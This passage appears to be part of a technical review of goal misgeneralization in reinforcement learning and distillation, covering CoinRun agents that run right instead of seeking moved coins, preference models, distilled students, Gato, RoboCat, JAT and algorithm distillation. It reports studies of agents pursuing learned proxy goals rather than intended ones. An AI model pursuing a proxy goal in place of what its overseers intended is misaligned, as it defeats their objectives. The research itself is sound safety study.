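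Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because a randomly placed coin is often on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small lead may come from dodging monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

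Coins may still have some effect on the agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than they calculated a policy that ignored it would. They also built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, to test whether it was heading for the wall or just moving right. It went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The agent's critic gave its highest estimates of future reward just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates.

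Other games produced similar results. A mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner of its maze kept going there, like the mice of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another game, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where the agents collected every key before opening the last chest, even though they needed only half of them. The agents also sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

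In the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that such results should not be surprising. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, and the agent need not represent the reward or pursue it. When a CoinRun agent touches the coin, training strengthens running right and jumping over obstacles. It strengthens looking for the coin only if something like that helped to produce the actions. Moving the coin in some training levels makes looking for it useful, and when Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of them, the agents became much better at going for moved coins.

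### Goals with a history

An agent that has learned to go for one object may still prefer another. Brown and Young found that their maze agents favored some shapes and colors over others, and they built a simple model of how these preferences form. In the model, each feature, such as "red" or "cross", has a value, and an object's score is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises those values until the object's score reaches a fixed target.

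Suppose the target is 4, all values start at zero, and every feature is equally easy to learn. An agent trained on red diamonds ends up with a value of 2 for red and 2 for diamond. When it then trains on red crosses, a red cross already scores 2 because it is red, so the values of red and cross each need to rise by only 1. The agent ends with 3 for red, 1 for cross and still 2 for diamond. It now gives a red diamond a score of 5 and a red cross a score of 4, even though it was most recently rewarded for reaching red crosses.

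Brown and Young saw each part of this simplified example in real agents. Early preferences persisted, and features shared between stages gained strength and held back the learning of new ones. The full model also allows agents to learn some features faster than others, and allows training on one feature to change the value of another. With 57 shared parameters, it fitted the preferences of 298 agents better than several alternatives, and a version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a variant that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order probably explains only a small part of the differences between agents. All the agents had the same network design, and each training sequence used a single random seed.

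Anyone who distills such an agent needs to measure its preferences first. Otherwise, a faithful copy may be mistaken for a failure. For example, a student may go for red diamonds because its teacher does, even though the teacher was last rewarded for red crosses.

### Copies that outperform their teachers

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO teachers on only ten levels of each Procgen game. They then trained randomly initialized students, without reward, to match the teachers' action probabilities in situations the teachers had encountered. On unseen levels, the students scored clearly higher than their teachers in BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber. The size of the effect varied a lot between games.

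Lyle and colleagues explain the improvement in terms of interference, meaning how much a training update on one state changes the network's outputs for other states. A network needs some interference to handle states it has never seen, which a lookup table can't do because it has none.

Temporal difference learning, the usual way to train a critic, tends to reduce interference. It adjusts the estimate for each state toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Lyle and colleagues analyze this by splitting the critic's error into patterns across the states. In a simplified setting with a separate estimate for every state, each pattern shrinks as

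$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}$$

where $t$ is training time, $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward, and $\lambda$ measures how smoothly the pattern varies from one state to the next. An error that is the same everywhere has $\lambda = 1$, and one that flips sign at every step has $\lambda = -1$. With a discount of 0.99, the exponents are 0.01 and 1.99 per unit of time, so the jagged error disappears about 200 times faster. The critic therefore fits abrupt differences between neighboring states first and learns the broad pattern late. A network that has to fit abrupt differences early on learns to treat similar states separately.

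Measurements on Atari agents supported this account. In games with frequent rewards, deep Q-networks had less interference after training than with random weights. PPO's actor doesn't learn by temporal differences, but its critic does, and in these teachers the two shared most of their layers. A new student avoids temporal-difference learning and trains on targets that no longer change. Lyle and colleagues credit both advantages, but their Procgen experiment doesn't separate the two.

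Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already emphasized the changing targets. Like the AdA researchers, they think a network has trouble getting rid of features it learned early if these remain somewhat useful, and they call these legacy features. They demonstrated the effect with an image classifier first trained on partly wrong labels. The labels were all correct for the last 1,500 of 2,500 passes through the data, and the network fitted them almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new images never fully recovered. A new network trained only on the damaged classifier's answers to the training images did recover the lost accuracy.

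Igl and colleagues' method for agents, ITER, replaces the network with a newly trained copy several times during training. It improved scores on unseen levels, averaged over six Procgen games. In Climber, it did so without improving scores on the training levels. But the copies also learned from reward, and performance fell when Igl and colleagues removed the reward learning, so this is weaker evidence about copying than Lyle and colleagues' result.

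The two studies suggest that a new student can fail to inherit parts of its teacher that don't affect the teacher's outputs in training. These could include the reason the teacher runs right. Perhaps a CoinRun agent learns to run right before it has touched many coins, and then has little left to learn from the coin. A student starts with recordings of an expert that reaches the coin nearly every time, so it might learn to associate the last few steps with the coin. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to assume that the student will run past a moved coin just because its teacher does.

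### The student that runs right and jumps

*Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning* (Guillet, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) gives a different reason to expect copies to generalize. An agent trained on a single level can succeed by memorizing the background. A student that copies many such agents, each trained on its own level, can't rely on any one background, so it has to find something that works across levels.

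The first test used a pendulum that an agent has to swing upright. The agent received three useful inputs mixed with redundant and noisy ones, and some of the redundant inputs changed between versions of the task. The specialists relied on many of the extra inputs, but a student that copied twelve of the specialists relied almost entirely on the three useful ones.

For CoinRun, Guillet and colleagues trained 50 specialists on one level each and distilled them into one student. The student finished more than half of 100 unseen levels. They note that running right and jumping as soon as possible is enough to finish many CoinRun levels. Most of the student's failures came from running into enemies.

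The pendulum result helps explain why the student could end up like this. Copying many specialists filtered out cues that were noisy or changed between tasks. In CoinRun, the cue "right" is neither noisy nor changing, because it is the correct direction in every level, and it is easier to learn than the appearance of a coin.

### When copies fall short

*Proximal Policy Distillation* (Spigler, 2024) compared three kinds of student on four Procgen games. One copied the teacher's play, one used on-policy distillation, and one combined on-policy distillation with reward, as in kickstarting. Teachers and students trained on the same 200 levels of each game. The scores below are for students with about seven times as many parameters as their teachers. Each cell gives the score on training levels, then the score on unseen levels.

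| Game | Teacher | Copy, teacher plays | Copy, student plays | Copy plus reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 7.29 / 6.28 | 6.63 / 5.70 | 6.91 / 5.74 | 7.25 / 6.45 |
| Jumper | 8.39 / 5.34 | 8.29 / 5.60 | 8.43 / 5.90 | 8.43 / 5.73 |
| Miner | 6.64 / 4.57 | 3.08 / 2.37 | 4.11 / 3.34 | 5.61 / 4.43 |
| Ninja | 6.38 / 4.44 | 5.23 / 4.29 | 5.12 / 4.58 | 5.65 / 4.57 |

Judging by its score, with a coin worth 10 points, the CoinRun teacher reached the coin in about 63% of unseen levels. Both pure copies and the smaller ones that Spigler tested did worse. Only students that also received reward beat the CoinRun teacher. In Jumper, both pure copies beat the teacher on unseen levels. In Ninja, the student that played the game itself during training scored well below its teacher on familiar levels but slightly above it on new ones.

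These results are less favorable to copying than those of Lyle and colleagues. One possible reason, on the interference account, is that Spigler's teachers had separate networks for the actor and the critic, so the critic's training could not damage the actor. The teachers had also seen twenty times as many levels, which left less overfitting for a copy to remove. The students also trained for only 2 million steps, compared with 30 million for the teachers.

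Spigler also damaged some teachers by adding random noise to their weights. On unseen levels of the four games, the damaged teachers kept about 65% of their original scores. Copies trained only to imitate them reached 63% or 64%, and copies that also learned from reward reached 71%. A new network copies the faults that show in its teacher's actions, though it may not inherit others.

### Why new levels don't reveal the goal

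These CoinRun scores can't distinguish a copy whose goal is to get the coin from one whose goal is to go right. The unseen levels have different platforms and enemies, but the coin is still at the right-hand end, so both goals lead to the same place. As in the corridor example, the training data fit both goals, and here the test levels do too. A student whose score rises from 57% to 65% of levels has become better at getting past obstacles, but if its goal is to go right, distillation has produced a more competent agent with the wrong goal.

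Other games, such as Jumper, can be more informative. In Jumper, a rabbit has to find a carrot whose position varies between levels, and an on-screen compass shows where it is. Copies that beat their teacher on unseen levels must have some way of reaching the carrot in new places. That is modest evidence that pure copying can preserve goal pursuit when the goal's position varies across the training levels. But the copies may be following the compass, and we can't tell from the scores whether they would still go to the carrot if the compass pointed elsewhere.

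The original Procgen maze also puts the cheese in random places, so a copy's success there would be stronger evidence about its goal than success in CoinRun. Maze isn't among the five games in which Lyle and colleagues report clear improvements.

### Distill the runner, then move the coin

A direct test would start with a CoinRun teacher that ignores the coin when it is moved. The student would learn to copy this teacher, without reward, in levels where the coin is at the right-hand end. Researchers would then move the coin and compare how the two behave. If the student plays during distillation, it must play only ordinary levels, because a teacher that labels moved-coin levels would show the student what to do in the test.

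A copy can pursue the wrong goal even if it never trained on reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the problem for any learning system and give an example that involves only imitation. They showed the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher produced the question "What's 6?" before answering. The samples were consistent with both rules "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question", and Gopher behaved as if it had learned the second.

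The moved-coin test would distinguish the three things that a student might inherit:

| Test | The intended objective (get the coin) | The teacher's learned goal (go right) | Only the teacher's action frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moved off the usual path | Makes a detour to the coin | Runs past it to the end | Shows no stable tendency |
| Coin moved, end wall passable | Turns back for the coin | Runs through the wall | May get stuck at the unfamiliar scene |
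| Agreement with the teacher when the coin is moved | Low near the coin | High throughout | High only where the scene looks familiar |

A student that ran past the coin would fit the middle column, but students of this type might run right whatever their teacher's goal. The experiment therefore needs a second teacher that goes to the coin even when it has been moved. Researchers could produce one by placing the coin randomly in some of its training levels. Both teachers would label the same frames from ordinary levels, and two otherwise identical students would each learn from a different teacher's labels.

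If only the coin-seeker's student went for the moved coin, the students would have differed because their teachers' goals did. If both students ran past the coin, copying would have lost the coin-seeker's goal. If both went for the coin, the runner's student would have acquired the intended objective from a teacher that never had it, only because of how such students learn.

### What could change the result

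It matters whether a student trains on its teacher's recorded actions or on the teacher's full action probabilities, called soft targets. The coin is off the screen for most of a CoinRun level, so even a coin-seeking agent has to run right until the coin appears. Any difference between a coin-seeking teacher and one whose goal is to run right would therefore show mainly in the last part of the level. Suppose that, with the coin in view, the coin-seeker presses right with probability 0.99 and the runner with probability 0.97. A student that sees only recorded actions would need about 500 such frames before the evidence favored the correct teacher by 100 to 1. A student trained on soft targets would see the difference in every such frame.

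A student could reproduce that difference perfectly without learning the goal behind it, for example by learning to be more certain near the end wall. That rule would not make it turn around for a coin it had already passed. Soft targets might also transmit any weak interest the runner has in coins, so the runner's student could go for a moved coin slightly more often than chance without having a goal that its teacher lacked.

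The student's own biases could matter more than the targets. Shah and colleagues note that chance factors, such as the random starting weights, also matter. A student already trained to recognize objects in photographs might notice the coin sooner than a network with random weights, and one previously trained on another game might bring preferences from it. The comparison should therefore include several kinds of student and several random seeds for each.

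Counting coins is a poor way to score the test, because an agent that just runs to the right collects more than half of them. At rates like those Armstrong and colleagues measured, the gap between 59.13% and 55.50% reaches two standard errors only after about 1,500 levels per agent. The 100 levels Guillet and colleagues used would be far too few to detect a difference that small. Placing every coin where the agent has to detour to reach it would make the result much clearer.

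A student that misses the coin may also just be incompetent. Shah and colleagues call a system capable of a task if a little extra training lets it do the task well, so researchers could briefly train a copy of the student with reward for reaching moved coins and see how fast it learns. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues instead calculated the probability that a path came from goal-seeking rather than a fixed set of reactions. The probability was 99.99% for a path to the goal's old location and 7% for the path of an agent that wandered after starting in an unfamiliar place. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

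The experiment would take little compute. Langosco and colleagues trained each of their teachers in about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, and distillation usually needs less training than that. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

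## Gato: one network trained on hundreds of expert agents

DeepMind trained Gato to imitate hundreds of expert agents. It uses one set of weights to play Atari games, make simulated bodies walk, follow written instructions in grid worlds and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It also captions images and holds conversations, though not very well. Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained it on 604 tasks (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). All but eight were control tasks, and most of the teachers for the control tasks were reinforcement-learning specialists.

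Those teachers had many different goals, so they had no common goal for Gato to inherit. At best, Gato learned many goals and uses its input to select the one that applies.

### One sequence for everything

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 1.2 billion parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, so Reed and colleagues had to turn all their data into tokens. They split text into word fragments and images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each button press became one token. Joint angles and motor commands can take any value within a range, so the researchers sorted each value into one of 1,024 bins and gave each bin its own token.

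Each recorded time step consists of the tokens for the observation, a separator, and the tokens for the expert's action. To play a game, Gato receives an observation, produces an action one token at a time, and then receives the resulting observation.

For a sequence of $L$ tokens, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l \,\ln p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

where $m_l$ is 1 if token $l$ is text or part of an expert's action, and 0 otherwise. On the control tasks this amounts to behavior cloning by a student that can see a little of the past. The mask removes images and other observations from the loss, so Gato doesn't have to learn what will happen after it acts. The sequences contain no rewards either.

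Gato's context holds 1,024 tokens, and a single image can use more than a hundred of them, so its input covers only a little of the past. In some environments, that is just the last few time steps.

### How outcomes enter without a reward loss

The rewards still influenced training, because they determined which episodes Gato learned from. Reed and colleagues mostly recorded specialists that were still training, so the recordings included many poor episodes. They found it effective to keep only episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert return, which is the specialist's best average return over a long run of episodes. For the block-stacking robot, they kept only successful episodes.

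Bayes' rule shows what such a filter does. If the teacher takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, then its probability in the episodes that remain is

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{kept} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{kept} \mid s)}$$

Suppose a robot arm uses two grips equally often, and succeeds 90% of the time with one and 50% of the time with the other. Its overall success rate is 70%, and 64% of its successful episodes use the better grip. A student that clones only those episodes will also use the better grip 64% of the time, and will succeed in about 76% of its attempts. It outperforms its teacher even though its loss contains no reward. But filtering the episodes can only change how often the student takes actions that the teacher already takes, so it can't teach the student a third grip.

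A filter of this kind can also hide a teacher's wrong goal. Suppose a CoinRun agent that always runs right is recorded in levels with the coin in random places. The filter would keep only the episodes in which the coin was in the agent's path. These would all end at the coin, as if the agent had been seeking it, but none would include a detour to reach it, so "go right" would still predict every action. Reed and colleagues trained Gato on all sixteen Procgen games, including CoinRun, but they report no test with moved coins.

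Prompts also gave Gato information about outcomes. Many tasks share the same body and controls, so a prompt is needed to identify the task. Reed and colleagues began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another episode by the same teacher on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, so about one sequence in eight began by showing how the task ends. They describe this as a form of goal conditioning.

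A network given such a prompt could learn to bring about the result it shows, or to recognize the task and do what that expert usually did. Both give the same predictions when a task has only one goal. The published results do little to distinguish them, because Gato was by default given the beginning of a successful demonstration at test time. Different prompt structures made little difference in preliminary experiments, and prompting did not significantly improve performance in new environments.

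Without a prompt, Gato has to infer its task partly from its own actions. If a few of them happen to look like the start of a different task, it may carry on with that one instead. Reed and colleagues mention this risk as a reason for using prompts. So if Gato has goals, a few chance actions could switch it from one to another.

### Performance on familiar tasks

Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where a random policy gets 0% and the expert gets 100%. It scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, but its averages varied a lot by domain:

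| Domain | Training tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (written instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 93.2% |
| DeepMind Lab | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | 68.0% |
| Procgen | 16 | 60.8% |
| Atari, main set | 51 | 30.9% |

DeepMind Lab levels make up a large share of the 450 tasks. Most of them use nearly the same map in every episode and vary mainly in details like wall colors and lighting, so a high score there is little evidence of what Gato would do if the goal moved. BabyAI is more informative because the instruction determines the goal, and a student that ignored it would often do the wrong thing. But the BabyAI teacher was a scripted bot with information that Gato lacked, so Gato's success there can't show what students inherit from teachers trained by reinforcement learning.

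Gato played at least as well as the average human in 23 Atari games. A version of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44. The experts for the other seven games were below human level themselves, so this version reached human level in every game where its experts had. Gato's lower scores therefore seem to come from sharing one network among so many tasks rather than from a limit on what imitation can copy.

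### Four new tasks

To test Gato on new tasks, Reed and colleagues left four out of the training data: swinging up a pole on a cart, a robot assembly task, a DeepMind Lab level that requires collecting green apples before gold ones, and the Atari game Boxing. Ideally, Gato would have done each task after being prompted with a demonstration, but the demonstrations were too long for its context. Reed and colleagues instead fine-tuned a version with 364 million parameters on up to 1,000 good episodes of each task.

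Pretraining on all the data gave the best results on the pole and assembly tasks. On the apple task, pretraining on DeepMind Lab alone was enough to nearly reach the maximum score. In Boxing, a network with random starting weights did better than any pretrained one. Reed and colleagues suspect this is because the game looks too different from the rest of the data.

These experiments measure how much earlier training helps Gato learn a new task from examples. The examples show an expert achieving the new goal, so we can't learn from these experiments what Gato would have pursued without the examples.

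### Red on blue, then blue on green

The robot stacking experiments come closer to testing Gato with a changed goal. In every stacking episode in Gato's pretraining data, the arm put the red block on the blue one and ignored the green one. The standard test used blocks of unfamiliar shapes but kept the same goal. Gato succeeded in 24.5% of attempts with one set of blocks and 66.5% with another, close to the results of a network trained by behavioral cloning on the stacking task alone.

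Reed and colleagues then changed the goal to putting the blue object on the green one. They used a 3D mouse to steer the arm through 500 demonstrations, which took two hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated ones. The fine-tuned Gato succeeded in 60% of its attempts. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%.

The network that started untrained consistently moved toward the blue block and occasionally put it on the green one, but almost never produced a stable stack. The demonstrations had taught it which block to move, and to some extent where, but not how to stack. Gato already had most of the stacking skill from its earlier training, so the result is good evidence that a copied skill can serve a new goal. The result gives no sign that Gato copied the old goal along with the skill, and if it did, 500 demonstrations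 were enough to override that goal most of the time.

Reed and colleagues don't report what Gato did with these blocks before fine-tuning. It might have kept putting red on blue, and they also don't say whether any of the fine-tuned network's failures ended that way. A prompt could have shown Gato a finished blue-on-green stack, but the robot needed 20 decisions per second, so the team cut the context to a length of 1. That apparently left no room for a prompt, so only new training could give the arm a new goal.

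### How the student beat its expert

In a separate experiment, Reed and colleagues fine-tuned Gato on an expert's recordings of the original red-on-blue task with the test blocks. Gato matched the expert when fine-tuned on 10 episodes and surpassed it with 100 or 1,000. Its performance dropped slightly with 5,000.

This experiment dropped the success filter and conditioned Gato on each episode's return, so the training data included failures as well as successes, each labeled with its return. Given a high return as its label, a network trained this way produces the actions that the expert tends to take in episodes that go well. The arithmetic is the same as for the two grips. Gato learned how the expert's good episodes differ from its bad ones, without ever searching for actions that would earn more reward.

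Gato may also have done better than its teacher because, like the Atari students of Rusu and colleagues, it failed to copy some of the teacher's random errors. The reported fine-tuning result was the best of a series of evaluations, which inflates it a little. None of these explanations requires Gato to prefer finished stacks more strongly than its teacher did.

### RoboCat and a picture of the goal

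Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) trained *RoboCat*, a similar transformer for robot arms, and gave it an image of the goal at every time step, which Gato's arm had lacked. These images are usually easy to get, because every episode reaches its own last image, which can then serve as the goal for the earlier steps even if the episode was a failure. For successful episodes, they also used the last image of another success at the same task. The data came from reinforcement-learning specialists, people steering the arms, and earlier versions of RoboCat.

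To test generalization, the researchers trained a limited version of the model without any examples of stacking a blue object on a green one, then gave it pictures of finished blue-on-green stacks. The experiments used two types of robot arm, the Panda and the Sawyer.

| Arm | Training tasks | Blue on green with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Panda | 30 stacking, 11 tower, 30 pyramid | Generalized |
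| Simulated Sawyer | 23 stacking | Did not generalize |
| Real Sawyer | 4 stacking | 0% success |

This is a moved-goal test of a network that learned purely by imitation, and the simulated Panda passed it. The variety of its training tasks may explain why. Three blocks can form six ordered pairs, so six sets of objects give 36 combinations. Bousmalis and colleagues trained the Panda on 30 stacking tasks and held out six, so it had apparently practiced five of the six pairs with every set. To predict the experts' actions, the network had to use the colors in the image.

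The real Sawyer had apparently only stacked the red block on the blue one. The colors in its goal pictures never changed what it should do, so it could do the task without learning to use them. But varied goals aren't sufficient, because the simulated Sawyer must have been trained on several stacking orders and still failed. Only the Panda had also built towers and pyramids, which may have helped.

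Bousmalis and colleagues report a success rate of 0%, but not whether the real arm fumbled or competently put red on blue. After 500 demonstrations of the new task, the success rate rose to 88%. Gato reached 60% on the same data, but it had not previously trained with those blocks.

The picture supplied the Panda's goal, and the network had learned to do what pictures show, so the robot's success also differs from inheriting a goal. A specialist that always puts red on blue can help teach a network to follow pictures only in combination with specialists that do something else. The student then learns to follow goals, an ability none of those teachers needed.

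Bousmalis and colleagues then trained RoboCat on its own experience. They fine-tuned copies on new tasks, used them to collect more episodes, and trained a new general network on all the data. In a smaller experiment on four tasks, adding the self-collected episodes worked better than using only the 500 human demonstrations per task. Learned success detectors classified the new episodes as successes or failures, so outcomes again helped to select the data. Bousmalis and colleagues acknowledge that the loop partly implements reinforcement learning, even though each round of training is supervised.

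### The open replication

DeepMind did not release Gato, but Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues built an open counterpart called JAT and published its data and expert agents (*Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, 2024). JAT has less than a sixth of Gato's parameters and needs no prompt. Unlike Gato, it learns to predict the next observation as well as the next action. In a small experiment on six tasks, giving this observation objective a small weight raised the average score from 94.5% to 99.1% of the expert's.

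Across all its tasks, JAT averaged 65.8% of the expert level, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results. It exceeded human performance in 21 Atari games but often fell far short of its teachers. In Breakout, the expert averaged 703 points and JAT 8.8. JAT didn't learn some Meta-World tasks, such as basketball. Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell which task it was facing, since all the Meta-World tasks have the same observations and controls. A student that can't identify its task can fail even if it has learned how to pursue every goal.

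JAT was originally tested only on tasks from its training. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, retrained it and tested it on Atari games and Meta-World tasks it had not seen. It failed in most of them, even after fine-tuning on demonstrations. A far simpler agent did better by searching a few demonstrations of the new task for the state most similar to the current one, then repeating the action recorded there. This agent had no training on other tasks and no component that could represent an outcome. A student's good score after a few demonstrations of a new task is therefore poor evidence that it pursues goals.

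Sridhar and colleagues also trained a transformer to improve on the retrieved action. It beat the simple agent, but without the retrieved action mixed into its output, it did no better than chance in new environments. These were entirely new games and tasks, a much harder test than a familiar game with its goal moved. Because the transformer couldn't play them at all on its own, the result doesn't show which goals it would pursue if it could.

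Reed and colleagues worried about the opposite problem, that a general agent might carry behavior such as arcade fighting into a context where that behavior would be harmful. Gallouédec and colleagues raise the same concern but know of no work that demonstrates such transfer.

### Newer generalists and changed goals

Robotics researchers have since applied this method to larger models. *RLDG* (2024) describes training a reinforcement-learning specialist for each narrow task, such as inserting one kind of connector, and fine-tuning a general robot model on the specialists' data. The fine-tuned models generalized better than the specialists, but their breadth may not have come from the specialists, because the general model had already been trained on a wide range of robot tasks.

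*COMPASS* (2025) merges navigation specialists for several robot bodies into one network, which performs about as well as the specialists and sometimes better. In a simulated warehouse, the network made one humanoid robot lean to the side to pass under a shelf, and sent another, which didn't fit, on a detour. This resembles a blocked-route test, but the network had learned from specialists for the different bodies, so it may have copied one robot's habit of squeezing through and the other's habit of keeping clear.

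*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) tests changed goals more directly by comparing cloning with reinforcement learning in navigation. Both agents had the same network for choosing actions and received a goal as input. They trained in four scenes, then faced new combinations of start and goal in those scenes and in scenes they had never seen. The agent trained on reward generalized better. The clone had learned from optimal paths, which contain no wrong turns and so no examples of recovering from one. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) reports that clones generalize better if their experts lacked some information and had to explore. Because the clone in the navigation comparison learned from optimal paths rather than from a reinforcement-learned agent, the comparison can't show how much of such an agent's ability a copy would keep.

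*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella et al., 2026) examines what a general robot model gains from practicing many tasks. One of its methods essentially applies Gato's filter, cloning only the successful episodes. The others train a critic on both successes and failures, then use it either to pick the best of several actions proposed by the unchanged model or to guide further training of the model.

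When the training tasks were varied enough, every method improved performance somewhat on tasks outside the training set, but the methods with a critic improved it much more. Including tasks that required different strategies was particularly important. Further training with the critic worked best, but using the critic only to choose among the unchanged model's proposed actions still beat cloning the successes. The model could evidently already produce better actions for unfamiliar tasks than the ones it usually took, but it needed the critic's estimates to select them. Policy distillation omits those estimates when it copies only a teacher's actions.

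## Algorithm distillation: copying the learning instead of the finished expert

Gato learned mostly from successful episodes, and its context was too short to show a teacher improving from one episode to the next. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) included both the failures and the improvement by training a transformer to imitate reinforcement learners' whole learning histories, from clumsy first episodes to expert last ones. In a task with an unknown goal, the student searched until it found the goal and then kept returning to it, without any change to its weights.

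### Training on histories

Laskin and colleagues trained agents from scratch on many separate tasks and saved every observation, action and reward in order. For their grid worlds, they gathered 2,000 histories from A3C, an algorithm that runs many copies of an agent in parallel. They then trained the transformer to predict each action from everything before it, including rewards and earlier episodes. The loss is essentially the one Gato used for its control tasks, so this is behavior cloning with a long context. Rewards are only inputs, and the loss doesn't favor an action for earning more reward.

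The student's context has to be long because a learner's behavior hardly changes within one episode. A student that sees only the current episode can predict the next action fairly well by continuing the same behavior. Over several episodes the learner improves, so to predict its next action, the student has to act slightly better than the learner did in the episodes in the context. Improvement began to appear with contexts of about one episode, and two to four episodes were enough for nearly optimal learning.

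To evaluate the student, Laskin and colleagues froze its weights and started it with an empty context, which it filled with its own attempts. They compared it with RL², a method that teaches a network to adapt to new tasks by training it directly on reward over several episodes at a time. They treated RL²'s final performance as a rough upper limit.

| Task | What the student has to find | Student's final performance |
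|---|---|---|
| Adversarial bandit | The best of ten arms, within 100 pulls | Close to the algorithm it copied |
| Dark Room | An invisible goal in a 9-by-9 grid | Matched RL² |
| Dark Room (Hard) | The same in a 17-by-17 grid, with a single reward per episode | Matched RL² |
| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key, then an invisible door | Matched RL² |
| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D pool, from camera images | Within 13% of RL² |

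Fewer than 2,000 of Dark Key-to-Door's 6,561 combinations of key and door appeared in training, so most of the combinations the student found were new to it. In a later moved-goal test, described in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) held out a tenth of Dark Room's 81 goals, and students trained only by imitating learning histories could find those as well.

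The student also learned in far fewer steps than its teacher. Much of this speedup comes from how the researchers recorded the data. A3C learned from 100 copies of the agent at once, and each copy's experience became a separate history. In any one history, the agent improves much faster than it could have from that copy's experience alone. To predict the agent's actions, the student has to improve that fast from a single stream of experience. Laskin and colleagues got a similar speedup from a single-copy A3C by keeping only every tenth episode.

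### One run in Dark Room

In Dark Room, the agent sees only its own coordinates. It starts each 20-step episode in the center, at (5, 5), and can step in four directions or stay put. It earns 1 point for each step that ends on the goal. Suppose the goal is at (7, 8), five steps away. The run below is invented, and a real student would usually need more episodes.

| Episode | What the context contains | What the student does | Points |
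|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Wanders like an untrained agent | 0 |
| 2 | One failure | Wanders elsewhere | 0 |
| 3 | Two failures | Happens on (7, 8) at step 13, then steps off | 1 |
| 4 | Two failures and a reward at (7, 8) | Reaches (7, 8) at step 7, but strays from it a few times | 9 |
| 5 | A better episode at the same place | Walks there in five steps and stays | 16 |

In episode 1, the student wanders because learners in the training histories wandered before they had received any reward. In episode 4, it heads for (7, 8) because those learners tended to return to places where they had been rewarded. By episode 5, it gets the most points possible with this goal.

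The weights are the same in all five episodes, so the only record of the goal is in the context. Old steps drop out as new ones come in, but each successful episode adds another record of the reward. A long enough run of failures would push all of these records out. Ma and colleagues showed similar forgetting in a bandit task by inserting 50 or more meaningless steps halfway through. A student with a short context lost what it had learned about the arms and had to explore again, while one that compressed old experience into a separate memory did not.

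### The student that saw only experts

Laskin and colleagues trained a second student on expert episodes alone. It had the same architecture, long context and loss as the first, and its input included rewards. They call this expert distillation and consider it the closest counterpart to Gato, although Gato had a shorter context and no rewards in its input.

The expert-trained student's score stayed flat or fell over successive episodes in both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze. It improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where it started each episode in a random place and sometimes landed near the key. When the researchers filled its context with episodes from a half-trained agent in Dark Room, the student improved a little and then stayed at about that agent's level. The student trained on histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal.

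A formula from Ma and colleagues helps to explain the difference. The student that predicts best chooses actions with probability

$$\pi^*(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_t)\, P(a_t \mid x_t, M)$$

where $x_t$ is the history it sees and $M$ is a possible task. It works out which tasks fit the history, then mixes the actions its teacher would take in each. (If the student saw everything a learning algorithm had experienced, it wouldn't need to guess the task, because the algorithm doesn't know the task either. Guessing helps because the teacher's weights reflect experience that the context leaves out.)

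In the example room, the expert-trained student starts with an empty context. It picks a goal it has seen experts walk to, say (2, 3), goes there, stands still and gets no points. An expert whose goal was (2, 3) would have collected points there, and an expert with any other goal would not have stopped there. So if experts never err, this history has probability zero under every task, and the formula gives no answer. If they err occasionally, the formula favors trying somewhere else, but such histories are so rare in the data that training does little to teach the network this. Training favors the simpler rule of returning to where the last episode ended, because each episode in the data ends where the previous one did. A forum post, *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, speculates that the student learns this rule and keeps returning to the same wrong square.

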